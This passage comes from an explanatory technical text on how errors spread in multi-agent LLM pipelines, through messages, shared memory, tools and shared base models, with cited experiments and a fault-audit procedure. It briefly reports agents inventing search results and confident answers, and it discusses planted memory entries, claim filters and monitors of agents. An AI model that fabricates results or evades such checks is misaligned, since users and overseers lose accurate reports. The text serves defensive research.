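The share settles at about 97 per cent, close to the 98 per cent that the experiment reached.

Better recovery alone cannot stop this growth, because the recovery rate is a probability and cannot exceed 1, which is less than 1.48. Even if every agent dropped the claim after one round, each holder would first pass it to about one and a half others on average, and the equation predicts that about 23 per cent of the group would hold it at any time. A real group of five might still lose the claim by chance, which the equation cannot show because it describes only averages.

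To stop growth, a designer has to lower the adoption rate or remove links. The adoption rate would have to fall below 0.25 at a recovery rate of 1, and below about 0.006 at the measured recovery rate. If the five agents formed a one-way ring, each reading only one other, the eigenvalue would be 1, and any recovery rate above 0.37 would stop growth.

### A chain that breaks the rule

The condition makes the wrong prediction for a one-way chain, in which each agent reads only the one before it. The best-fit values were β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005. The chain's matrix has zero as its only eigenvalue, so βλ is 0, which is less than δ, and the condition predicts that the claim will die out. In the experiment, however, 92 per cent of the agents had the codeword at the end.

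The equation itself works well for the chain. If the first of five agents starts with the claim, and we ignore the tiny recovery rate, the second and third agents almost certainly hold it after four rounds. The fourth has a 98 per cent chance of holding it and the fifth a 72 per cent chance. The average across all five agents is 94 per cent.

The condition fails because an eigenvalue describes long-run behavior, when a claim can return to agents that have dropped it. In a chain, the claim cannot return, so it eventually disappears. But at a recovery rate of 0.005, the first agent takes about 138 rounds to reach a 50% chance of having dropped the claim, and the task ended after five.

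Many pipelines have no loops, and the largest eigenvalue of a message graph without loops is always zero, so a designer should instead multiply the adoption rates along each path. At an adoption rate of 0.92, a claim that has one chance to pass at each of four links reaches the end with probability 0.92⁴, or about 72 per cent. Halving the rate to 0.46 would cut that to about 4.5 per cent.

### How far to trust the equation

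The equation also uses a single adoption rate for all links, which cannot reproduce both the hub and the worker results. Xie and colleagues fitted rates of β = 0.67 and δ = 0 for a star. With those rates, if a claim starts in one worker of a star with one hub and three workers, the equation predicts an average share of about 88 per cent after three rounds, far above the 9.7 and 15.9 per cent in the experiments. The hub must be adopting claims from workers far less readily than workers adopt them from the hub, so a designer needs a separate rate for each direction.

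The close fit to the measured curves is also weaker evidence than it looks, because two adjustable rates had to match only four points for each layout. The codeword had no meaning, so the experiment measured how readily agents repeat a string, which may differ from how readily they believe a false statement.

Xie and colleagues later fitted the equation to records of real attacks, with an average squared error of 0.029, compared with 0.0045 or less for the codeword. They call the growth condition a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor of risk. It is still useful for comparing layouts that contain loops, because it shows that adding readers can cancel the benefit of more careful agents.

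### Filtering claims between agents

Xie and colleagues designed a filter that leaves the links between agents unchanged and screens every message before delivery. It works in four stages:

1. A language model splits the message into single claims.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims. Claims that follow from the record pass, claims that contradict it count as rejected, and all others count as uncertain.
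3. The filter deals with uncertain claims according to its mode. In Speed mode it forwards them with a warning label. In Balanced mode it checks those that come from influential agents, such as hubs, against outside evidence. In Strict mode it checks them all.
4. If the message contains a rejected claim, the filter returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a new version. After a fixed number of attempts, it drops claims that still contradict the record and forwards those that are still uncertain with a stronger warning.

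A claim that passes with a warning does not enter the record, so the filter never uses it to approve a later one.

The researchers tested the filter on one framework from each layout (MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph), with both plain and disguised false claims. They compared it with three alternatives: asking each agent to review its own message, a guard that evaluates whole messages, and a guard that controls which agent may act next. In the table, a clean output is one the false claim did not affect, and tokens are the units of text a model reads or writes.

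| Protection | Clean final output | Clean and usable | Tokens per clean, usable result | Seconds per clean, usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| Whole-message guard | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| Guard on who acts next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Filter, Speed mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
| Filter, Balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Filter, Strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

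The two guards often kept the false claim out but left no usable answer. The whole-message guard replaces an unsafe message with a placeholder, which also removes the message's correct claims. A guard that works claim by claim avoids most of this loss.

Protection was weaker in some cases than the averages suggest. Speed mode kept only 58 per cent of final outputs clean for one kind of disguised claim in LangGraph, and all three modes kept only 77 per cent clean for another kind. Strict mode also needs roughly eight times the tokens and five times the time of runs without any protection, which used about 7,400 tokens and took 41 seconds in a separate test.

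When the filter detected bad claims but did not block them or send them back, only 3.1 per cent of outputs stayed clean, about the same as the 2.2 per cent with no filter. A monitor that only reports errors therefore does almost nothing to contain them, and this version still used about 35,000 tokens. Without the splitting step, the filter kept 40 per cent of outputs clean, with very large variation between runs.

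Xie and colleagues also fitted their equation to groups with and without the filter. In a four-agent AutoGen chat, Speed mode lowered the adoption rate from 0.26 to 0.05, and the share of affected agents at the end fell from 76 to 17 per cent. The condition for growth still holds with the filter, because the group's largest eigenvalue is 3, which makes βλ 0.15, and the fitted recovery rate is zero. The claim grows by about 15 per cent per round instead of 68 per cent, so it has not spread far when the task ends. In a group that talks for dozens of rounds, the same filter might only delay the spread.

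The filter can also introduce errors. In a small test, the model that compares claims with the record wrongly accepted 2.3 per cent of the unsupported claims. The filter uses GPT-4o-mini to judge uncertain claims with outside evidence. In the same test, but without that evidence, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 20.5 per cent. If the filter confirms a false claim, it then approves later messages because they agree with that claim. All the agents depend on this one record, so it is a common-cause risk, like the other shared records and tools in the next section.

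### What a 17-fold amplification measures

Kim, Gu and colleagues report in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) that groups of independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for groups with an orchestrator. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and layout, giving single agents and groups the same total number of steps.

| Layout | Exchange between agents | Amplification factor |
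|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | 1.0 |
| Centralized | Subagents report to an orchestrator | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus some messages between subagents | 5.1 |
| Decentralized | All agents debate with one another | 7.8 |
| Independent | None, and a program joins the outputs | 17.2 |

The factor of 17.2 is an estimate, from the tokens in the execution records, of the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. Kim and colleagues separately calculate the ratio of the groups' failure rate to the single agent's, which is only about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates are 46.6 per cent for a single agent and 37.0 per cent for independent groups, so the failure rates are 53.4 and 63.0 per cent, a ratio of 1.18. The ratio could not exceed 1.9 even if the groups always failed.

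The factor also does not measure how errors spread between agents, because the independent agents never exchange messages. A final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so every agent's mistakes end up in the result.

Suppose three agents each work on one part of a report, and each has a 10 per cent chance of making a mistake. The chance that the combined report contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent, even though no agent influenced another. If an orchestrator catches four out of five mistakes, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 per cent. The high factor for independent groups therefore points to missing checks, and the lower factor for centralized groups is consistent with an orchestrator catching some mistakes before it merges the results.

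When Kim and colleagues included this factor in a statistical model of performance along with other measures of coordination, its effect was indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.658). They conclude that efficiency and coordination overhead better explain the differences between layouts.

An orchestrator's checks also use more tokens. Centralized groups used 285 per cent more than single agents. They improved the average score on a financial analysis test by 81 per cent, but halved the success rate on a planning game in which each step depends on the one before. These results and the hub results above suggest that an orchestrator is a good place to check subagents' work, as long as something else checks the orchestrator.

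### One agent misled, or all of them

In triple redundancy, a fault in one copy does little harm, but voting cannot correct a bad input to all three. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these two situations for AI agents. It tests three open Qwen models in six workflows, including a sequence, a vote, a debate and a fully linked group, on questions that require combining facts from several documents. The researchers put an error either into the task text that several agents read or into the input of one agent.

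An error in the shared text lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while an error in one agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. If only one agent has seen the false statement, the others still have the correct text and can outvote or correct that agent. If all of them have read it, their agreement doesn't show that they are right.

The damage also depended on the workflow. With the 14-billion-parameter model, a shared error cut accuracy from 38 to 8 per cent in the fully linked group, but only from 34 to 28 per cent in a workflow with a feedback loop. The largest model was the most accurate in every workflow before the errors were introduced, but it then lost 21 to 33 percentage points, so a more capable model is not necessarily more robust.

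The comparison does not separate the number of agents misled from the amount of exposure, because an error in the shared text also appears in more places. The same thing happens in practice, since a designer who gives every agent the same document gives them all its mistakes. A later section examines one defence, which is to give agents separate contexts.

### When agents reduce errors

Errors do not always grow as text passes from agent to agent. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied errors that models make on their own, planting none in their main benchmark. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, from the Roman Empire to quantum computing, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote a new answer.

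They split every answer into single claims and scored each claim from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning less factual support. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell by about a third, from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

Some of this improvement may not come from correcting errors. Factual accuracy, measured separately, fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. If later agents had mostly replaced false claims with true ones, accuracy should have risen. They may instead have removed or softened unsupported claims and lost some correct details. The method also gives the worst score to any claim that resembles none of its reference facts, so an agent that leaves out unusual but true statements looks more reliable than one that keeps them. Jamshidi and colleagues describe the result as a trade-off between suppressing unsupported claims and preserving facts.

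This finding is compatible with the planted notice spreading to every agent, because Xie and colleagues followed one claim while Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over all the claims in an answer. That average can improve even if one error survives to the end.

The agents also had different means of detecting the errors. A model's training data covers photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, so it can compare an earlier agent's statement about them with what it already knows. It can't do this for a claim about where a company keeps its data, because the message is its only source, and having more agents read the message only produces more copies of the claim. Hermann Kopetz made the same point about flight computers, writing that a receiver can catch a wrong value only if it has something to compare it with.

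### Predicting the spread from local measurements

The epidemic equation uses one adoption rate for the whole group, but Yu and colleagues measure each agent separately and calculate how the whole system will respond. They run the same question twice, once with a planted error and once without, and ask a language model to judge how much the text entering and leaving each agent differs between the two runs. The model gives four scores from 0 to 1, for factual errors, invented content, unfaithfulness to the sources and irrelevance.

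From these scores they fit two tables of numbers for each agent. The first describes how differences in the task text and the incoming messages combine into a difference in the agent's input, and the second describes how much of that difference remains in the agent's output. To predict the effect on the final answer, they multiply the numbers along each path from the planted error to the answer and add the products.

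Consider a simplified case with one score instead of four, where agent A sends its result to B and C, and both report to D:

- A's output keeps 80 per cent of the difference in its input.
- B keeps 50 per cent of what it gets from A, and C keeps 25 per cent.
- D gives half weight to each of B and C, and keeps 90 per cent of the combined difference.

The path through B carries 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18 of the original difference, and the path through C carries 0.09, so the final answer shows 27 per cent of the difference that entered A. Replacing B with an agent that keeps only 10 per cent would lower the total to about 13 per cent, while the same change to C would lower it only to about 22 per cent.

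This method avoids the eigenvalue's problem with chains. When agents talk in rounds, Yu and colleagues treat each turn as a separate step, so the graph of a finished run has no loops. The number of paths is therefore finite, and the sum gives the total effect without any assumption about the long run.

The method ranked combinations of workflow and planted error by how strongly it predicted the error would affect the final answer. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the actual rankings across the three models, where 1 would be perfect. A direct fit from the planted error to the final answer, without the intermediate steps, reached 0.47.

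Predictions of size were much less accurate, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the 0.25 or 0.26 for the direct fit. Results varied widely across ten subject areas. For questions about DNA, the rank correlation was 0.93 and the average error was 0.02, while for photosynthesis they were 0.82 and 0.39. A designer could therefore use the method to choose the safer of two workflows, but not to estimate how often either will fail.

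The measurements depend on a language model as judge. When Yu and colleagues compared their judge with two stronger models, agreement was 0.87 for factual errors but only 0.60 for invented content, where 1 is perfect agreement. The prediction results come from an older scoring method, in which the judge also saw information about the planted error and was told to ignore it. All three models tested belong to one family, so the method might work less well for groups that mix models from different developers.

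### Finding where an error began

The agent whose output looks worst is often not the one that made the mistake. In the software library example, people may first notice the problem in the test report, although the fault was in the plan. Repairing the testing agent will not fix it, because the next plan will contain the same error.

Yu and colleagues subtract from each agent's decline in output quality the part explained by the agents that send it information. Suppose A's quality falls by 0.6 and B's by 0.7. If earlier measurements show that 90 per cent of a decline in A normally appears in B, then A accounts for 0.54 of B's decline, and B may have caused the remaining 0.16 itself. A receives nothing from other agents, so its whole decline of 0.6 is its own. The method therefore identifies A as the origin of the fault, although B's quality fell more.

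In a test with the first agent disabled, this method found the faulty agent in 77 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for choosing the agent with the largest change. It also cut the false alarm rate from 23 to 5 per cent. In another test, the researchers disabled agents at different points in six workflows and used each method to restore one agent's original instructions. With this method, accuracy rose from about 17 per cent to 31 per cent, close to the 32 per cent of the undamaged workflows.

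The value of outside evidence also depends on which agents receive it. Giving retrieved documents to one agent selected by the method raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16 per cent more tokens than no retrieval. Giving the same documents to every agent used far more tokens. It produced better results with the 14-billion-parameter model, about the same with the smallest, and slightly worse results with the largest.

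The faults in these tests are easier to locate than most real failures. A disabled agent wrote a placeholder instead of an answer, which is much more obvious than a fluent but wrong statement. The method also needs a healthy run of the same question for comparison, which an operator investigating a failure may not have.

The filter's record of claims can also help trace an error. Xie and colleagues point out that an operator can replay old messages through the same steps, even messages from a system that never used the filter, to find which agent first stated a claim and which agents repeated it. Once somebody has identified a claim as false, this shows how it spread. It helps less with an omission, such as a requirement that the planner left out, because there is no claim to trace.

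## Errors held in shared memory, tools and base models

A filter on messages can only stop an error that travels in a message. Agents may also share tools, an underlying language model, and a memory that outlasts the conversation. A fault in any of these can mislead several agents that have never exchanged a message.

### How a wrong entry survives in memory

An agent's memory is a store of text outside the model. The agent writes records into it, and later sessions or other agents search it and copy the best matches into their context. Suppose a request to a payments service fails because of a network outage, and the agent wrongly records that the service rejects batches of more than 100 items. The outage ends within minutes, but an agent that searches the memory a month later can still find the false record, with no sign of how it arose.

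In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) measured how long such errors last in an assistant that remembers text and images. They altered the records behind a question the assistant had answered correctly, let the rest of the conversation run, and asked the question again. Later steps vary by chance, so they also ran a control in which they only reordered the sentences in those records.

| Change to the record | Cases | Error still in memory at the end | Wrong answers | Wrong answers in the control |
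|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible wrong value | 133 | 80% | 45% | 2% |
| Fact removed | 130 | 65% | 28% | 3% |

When a record in memory was altered to hold a wrong value, 97 per cent of the wrong answers that followed quoted that record as evidence. A reader who checked only that an answer had a source in memory would therefore accept almost all of them. The wrong value raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points if nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 points if something did.

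Errors can become harder to notice as they age. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, put one false statement into an assistant's reply at the third turn of a conversation and followed it for 12 more turns, using two small open models. The error appeared in about 60 per cent of ordinary replies in the next turn, but in only 4 to 7 per cent by the last. The errors often persisted, though, and a direct question about the fact could still bring them out. An operator who watches only ordinary conversation could therefore conclude too early that an error has gone. Xiao and colleagues kept only the conversations in which the error had entered memory, so these figures don't measure how often errors do so.

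The design of the memory also affected how long the error lasted. The error gradually disappeared when the model rewrote the memory as a summary after every turn, but it mostly stayed when the memory kept each turn as a separate entry.

### One store with many readers

These experiments used one assistant with its own memory. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies teams of six agents that share a memory. In each of six rounds, the agents read their own documents and the shared memory, then propose claims. A rule decides which claims enter the memory, where all six agents can read them from the next round. At the end, a separate agent answers a question using only the memory. The researchers invented all the facts, so the models could not know them from training.

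If the memory held a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, the last agent repeated the claim in 97 to 99 per cent of tests with each of the four models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Opus 5.

Reducing the number of false entries in shared memory may not help much. In the Llama teams, one rule admitted only 11 per cent of the false claims, yet the final agent read a memory containing a false claim 98 per cent as often as it did with no rule. The agents propose the same claim repeatedly, and one admitted copy reaches the same readers as ten, so a check on writing to memory has to stop every copy of an error.

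### Checks before writing

The simplest remedy is to check a record before storing it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this on mistakes that agents make on their own. One agent answered questions about patient records, one planned a car's path and one identified network attacks. Each started with 100 to 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to about 2,400 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right.

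| What the agent stores | Patient records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every result | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Results that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Results that match the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Xiong and colleagues found that an agent tends to copy the stored result of a similar task, even when that result is wrong. The copy then enters memory as another example. Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new for two of the three agents and made almost no difference for the third.

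The last row stands for a careful human reviewer, which most systems can't provide for every record. The language model was a less reliable judge, and the driving agent did worse with results the model had approved than with no new results. A weak judge can also do harm when it decides what to delete. Xiong and colleagues removed records that had often led to poor results. Judging those results against the known answers raised the network agent's score from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent, but using the language model as judge lowered the score from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent.

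Li and colleagues compared several rules for deciding which claims enter a shared memory. A good rule admits true claims and rejects false ones. The table gives the percentage of each kind that entered the memory for two of the four models.

| Rule for admitting a claim | False claims, Qwen | True claims, Qwen | False claims, Claude | True claims, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the cited sources | 100 | 96 | 67 | 53 |
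| Approval by the same model acting as judge | 100 | 100 | 47 | 44 |
| Independent sources, with near-copies counted once | 31 | 13 | 25 | 11 |
| Recent, authoritative and uncontradicted source | 16 | 48 | 12 | 35 |

The majority rule fails because agents usually cite sources that support their claim. Counting independent sources, a possible remedy for copied claims, rejected true claims even more often than false ones, because many true claims also had only one original source. Mem0, a commercial memory system that merges duplicate entries as it writes them, still held a false claim about as often as a plain store, because merging copies of an error leaves one copy in memory.

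Only the last rule separated true from false claims well on these two models. With it, the final agent gave the false answer in 6 to 9 per cent of tests, compared with 22 to 47 per cent under the other rules that let it answer. But the rule depends on a label for the type of source, and the final agent never gave the right answer in scenarios that needed background facts without such a label. No practical rule consistently rejected exact copies, reworded copies and reworded copies with an authoritative label.

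That last case matters most if an attacker plants an entry. The attacker can word it to look legitimate, so a check that catches accidental errors may miss it. Good protection also needs control over who can write to the memory and who can set the labels.

### Undoing an entry and what came from it

Deleting a wrong entry does not undo what agents did while they relied on it. In the payments example, agents that read the false rule send batches of 100, and every batch succeeds. Another agent that summarizes the records of those batches may conclude that batches must be small and restore the deleted rule.

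*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. The paper's remedy is to store only a record of what happened in each task. An agent may infer rules from these records for the task at hand, but it discards the rules afterwards. The table shows the percentage of new tasks that the paper's agents completed with this method and with a version that kept the rules.

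| Model and task | Rules discarded | Rules kept |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, simulated household | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, online shopping | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, simulated household | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, online shopping | 54.0 | 47.3 |

Discarding the rules helped in all four settings, though by very different amounts. The experiment does not prove that error reproduction caused the difference, since the evidence for that mechanism is a statistical association between earlier and later rules. The remedy is also partial, because the records may contain actions that a bad rule caused.

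An operator who wants to correct an entry also needs its earlier value. *MoM* (2026) describes a test in which a memory system stores an object's location, receives a false update, and later receives a correction that says the update was wrong but doesn't repeat the original location. A system that kept old versions recovered the original location in every case, while the same system without them never did. Keeping old versions is not enough if the system cannot restore them. Graphiti, another memory system, still held the original location but had marked it as invalid. It had no operation to make the location valid again, and it recovered none of the originals.

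Withdrawn entries can also remain in use. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) cites a study of five memory systems, none of which enforced a withdrawal in every case. Two of the systems could return both the withdrawn record and its replacement, with the withdrawn record ranked first. One of these did so only when its default filter was switched off.

A full repair has to reach everything that came from the bad entry. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, built a procedure for this, which starts after someone has identified the bad entry:

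1. Use a log of what each step read and wrote to find everything that depends on the entry.
2. Keep any result that also rests on an unaffected source.
3. Delete the entry, and block the remaining records that still contain its false details.
4. Repeat only the steps that the final answer needs.

The procedure follows recorded dependencies, so it avoids the domino effect that Randell described, in which programs also lose sound work. It answered correctly in 85.3 per cent of 150 test cases. The best alternative, in which a language model decides what to repair, answered correctly in 77.3 per cent and needed more model calls. But when agents used the repaired memory again, the failure returned in 26.6 per cent of cases, against 12.1 per cent for the alternative. Wang, Yu and colleagues attribute this to the limited repetition in step 4. Step 2 is also lenient, because it keeps a plan that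 has one unaffected source, even if that source supports only half of the plan.

The procedure depends on a complete log. *MemTX* (2026), which describes a similar system, notes that if nobody recorded that one entry came from another, the repair misses the derived entry. That system also reverses tool actions where possible and otherwise records that their effects have escaped its control.

A log of how memory entries depend on one another has to exist before anything goes wrong. MemClaw, the memory service described in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), tracks where each entry came from, who may read it and which version is current. *ChronoMem* (2026) takes a cruder approach that needs no such log. It restores the whole memory to an earlier state, which removes everything derived from the bad entry but also every good entry written since.

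Tests of these remedies lag behind the designs. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, studies of shared memory rarely measure whether a withdrawal takes effect. None of the studies above tests expiry dates on their own. In the nearest test, Xiong and colleagues deleted records that agents had rarely used. This shrank the memory by more than half but usually changed the score by less than two percentage points, so it did little about errors. An expiry date would limit how long an accidental error lasts, but only if entries derived from a record inherit its date, because otherwise each new copy would get a later one.

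### Tools that return plausible errors

A search index, database or code library can pass the same mistake to every agent that uses it. The danger is greatest when the tool appears to work. *Debugging multi-agent AI*, a post by a developer at the monitoring software company Sentry, gives a small example. One agent argued for a technical decision, a second argued against it, and a third was meant to read both arguments and write a balanced analysis, but its analyses kept leaning to one side.

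The developer traced the problem to the second agent's web search. Its search terms matched the available data poorly, so each search returned one generic result, while the first agent got three or four solid facts. The third agent never saw the search results and gave more weight to the better-sourced argument. Every step had reported success, and the developer found the cause only by reading the tool outputs one by one.

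In this case only one of the two opposing agents received poor results, and the imbalance revealed the problem. If a faulty index had given both agents equally poor results, both arguments would have been weak and the final analysis might have looked balanced.

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, measured how readily agents accept false tool output by corrupting the results of a web search, a code executor and a subagent for 14 models. On average, agents adopted more than a third of the false results from each tool, and 68 per cent of those from web search. They often did so on questions that the same models answered correctly without a tool. Sometimes an agent questioned the result in its written reasoning, or even wrote the correct answer there, before adopting the false one.

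*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compares obvious and hidden faults across 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated a failure as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials when the tool reported an error, but in 58.8 per cent when it returned a wrong value in the right format. The second figure overstates how often they detected hidden faults, because they also reported problems in 26.8 per cent of trials where nothing was wrong. Asking the agents to check after every call did not close the gap between obvious and hidden faults.

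*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares agents that use a tool with the same agents working without its feedback. Reliable results helped, but persistently misleading results could make agents perform worse than they did without feedback.

The simplest remedy is to warn the agent. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) studies hidden failures in 15 real services. In its tests, agents often mentioned the warning and expressed less confidence, but usually gave a number anyway. A short instruction that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1 to 18.2 per cent, though results varied between models. The most reliable method was to let the harness, the ordinary code that runs the agent's tool calls, decide what happens to a suspect result. The harness checks every result and rechecks any that fail.

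This agrees with the experiments on messages, where detecting false claims without blocking them had almost no effect. A harness can check simple conditions, such as whether the parts of a bill add up to the total, but it can't catch a wrong price if the total is consistent with it.

A second model can also monitor the agent. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6 to 26 per cent of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident invented answer, usually because the agent accepted the bad data when it first received it. A monitor that compared the agent's work with the tool's structured output and told the agent what to correct made such answers less common.

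None of these studies tests the remedy aircraft designers would choose, which is to consult a second, independent tool. As with separately written programs, the benefit depends on how often the two fail together. Two search services with different names may well draw on the same pages, so the designer has to find out where each tool gets its data. Even if the tools are independent, a disagreement shows only that at least one is wrong, and choosing between them takes a third source or a person.

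### Agents that run on the same model

Many groups of agents run on one language model, with different instructions for each role. If the model learned something false in training or habitually makes a reasoning mistake, the agent that writes an answer and the agent that reviews it may both make the same error. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. Giving each agent a separate context does not remove this common-cause fault, because it comes from the shared model.

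*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. On a question with four options, two models guessing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Models agreed substantially more if they came from the same developer or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, so better models may be more likely to make the same mistake when they fail.

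Suppose a worker gets 10 per cent of four-option questions wrong. A reviewer, which also gets 10 per cent wrong, answers each question itself and objects if the answers differ. If the two fail independently and choose wrong answers at random, they agree on a wrong answer in about 0.3 per cent of questions. Now suppose the reviewer fails on 60 per cent of the questions the worker gets wrong, and chooses the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases. They now agree on a wrong answer in 3.6 per cent of all questions, about 11 times as often, although both models are as accurate as before. These numbers are only an illustration, but a designer can't tell from a reviewer's accuracy alone how many errors it will catch.

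Using models from different developers gives only limited protection against shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between each pair's errors was 0.74 to 0.82, averaging 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the errors always move together. For human forecasters, the typical range is 0.1 to 0.3.

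If the three models' errors are similar in size, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by only about 8 per cent at a correlation of 0.77. The reduction would be about 32 per cent at a correlation of 0.2, and about 42 per cent if the errors were independent.

These correlations probably overstate the models' shared mistakes, because forecasters can be wrong in the same direction without having made a mistake. This happens to every well-informed forecaster when an event with a 70 per cent chance does not occur. The human figures also come from other studies, which may have used different questions. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that three models are far from three independent opinions. The correlation between a reviewer's errors and the worker's could differ for code or facts, where questions have definite answers.

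Neither study tests a reviewer agent, and the indirect evidence is discouraging where a model checks its own work. In the shared-memory experiment by Li and colleagues, a Qwen judge admitted every claim that Qwen agents proposed. Jiang and colleagues asked the model that had built a memory to look for errors in it, without telling the model that its answer was wrong. It found no errors in two thirds of the cases where a record held a false value.

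A stronger model is not necessarily a better judge. Li and colleagues gave several judges the same set of claims. Claude wrongly admitted 7.7 per cent of the claims that should have been kept out, compared with 23 to 29 per cent for the smaller open models. But it had the lowest overall accuracy, 41 per cent, because it also held back many sound claims. Li and colleagues conclude that Claude was stricter but no better at telling true claims from false ones.

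A designer can test a proposed reviewer by collecting answers that the worker got wrong and counting how many the reviewer accepts. Running the same test with a reviewer on a different model shows whether the change is worth its price. Jiang and colleagues point out that if every version of a record contains the same wrong value, any check that relies on the memory will pass it. The reviewer needs evidence from outside the memory to find such an error, such as the original document or a fresh test against the payments service.

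## Designing and auditing an AI pipeline against single faults

A circuit designer puts one fault at each location in turn and traces it to the data. An auditor can do the same with a group of agents, but nobody can calculate exactly what an agent will do with a wrong statement. The auditor therefore assumes that every agent that reads an error believes and repeats it. This is too pessimistic for many errors, but in the experiments with planted claims, agents came close to this worst case when the claim was plausible and arrived through their instructions.

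### The procedure

1. List every agent, and everything that more than one agent depends on, such as instructions, documents, notes, memory, tools, the language model and the harness.
2. For each agent, write down what it reads and who reads what it writes.
3. Take one fault at a time. Assume that everything else works and that every agent adopts the errors it reads.
4. Count the contexts that the error enters, including the one where it began, until it meets a check that can stop it. A check qualifies only if it compares the text with evidence that the fault has not touched, and can block the text.
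5. Change the design where the count is largest, or where the error reaches the final result without meeting such a check. Then count again, because a change can open a new path.

The list of faults should draw on real failures as well as imagination. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the earliest mistake that caused the failure. In 42 per cent of the runs, an agent had adequate information but made a wrong decision. In 26 per cent, an agent made something up, such as the result of a search it had never run. In 11 per cent, an agent misread or ignored something it had received. Half the mistakes occurred within the first fifth of the run, and in ten runs the managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. Plans and briefs therefore need checking as much as finished work.

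An auditor who lists only the agents will miss some faults. In one group of 58 failed runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator in 26. In 25 of those, the script running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

In this study, a language model did the tracing by following a written protocol, and Wang and colleagues report no comparison between human annotators. In runs where an earlier study had marked the decisive mistake by hand, the model's choice was within one step of the marked one 59 per cent of the time. The count of content-filter crashes came from a text search, so it does not depend on the model's judgement.

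### One orchestrator, five subagents and a reviewer

Suppose a company wants to compare pumps from five suppliers. An orchestrator writes a brief for each supplier. Five subagents use the same search tool, write their findings in a shared notes file, and read each other's notes to keep their work consistent. The orchestrator merges the notes into a report. A reviewer then compares the report with the briefs and the notes, and can use the same search tool. All seven agents run on the same model.

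The customer asked for a pump that can handle water at 80 degrees, but the orchestrator writes 60 in the briefs. The subagents look for pumps rated for 60 degrees, the orchestrator recommends one, and the reviewer confirms that it meets the requirement in the briefs. The error is now in all seven contexts, and no agent had a reason to question it.

A fault in the search tool or the notes file can also spread through the pipeline. If the tool returns last year's prices, all five subagents write them down, and the reviewer finds the same prices when it searches. If one subagent mistakes a monthly rental price for a yearly one and writes it in the notes, the other four may convert their own figures to match, and the reviewer treats the notes as evidence.

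The designer makes five changes:

- The reviewer receives the customer's original request and compares the briefs with it before the orchestrator sends them.
- Subagents no longer read each other's notes, and every finding has to quote a passage from its source.
- The reviewer opens each quoted source directly on the supplier's own site before the finding enters the notes file, and does the same for the figures in the final report.
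- The reviewer starts every check with an empty context and runs on a model from a different developer.
- When the reviewer objects to something, the orchestrator opens the source itself before it changes the report.

| Single fault | Contexts reached before the changes | Contexts reached after | What stops the error after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator puts a wrong requirement in the briefs | 7 | 2 | The reviewer reads the original request |
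| The search tool returns old prices | 7 | 6 | The reviewer opens the supplier's price list |
| One subagent misreads a page | 7 | 2 | The reviewer opens the quoted passage |
| The notes file returns an old version of an entry | 7 | 2 | The reviewer compares the report with the sources |
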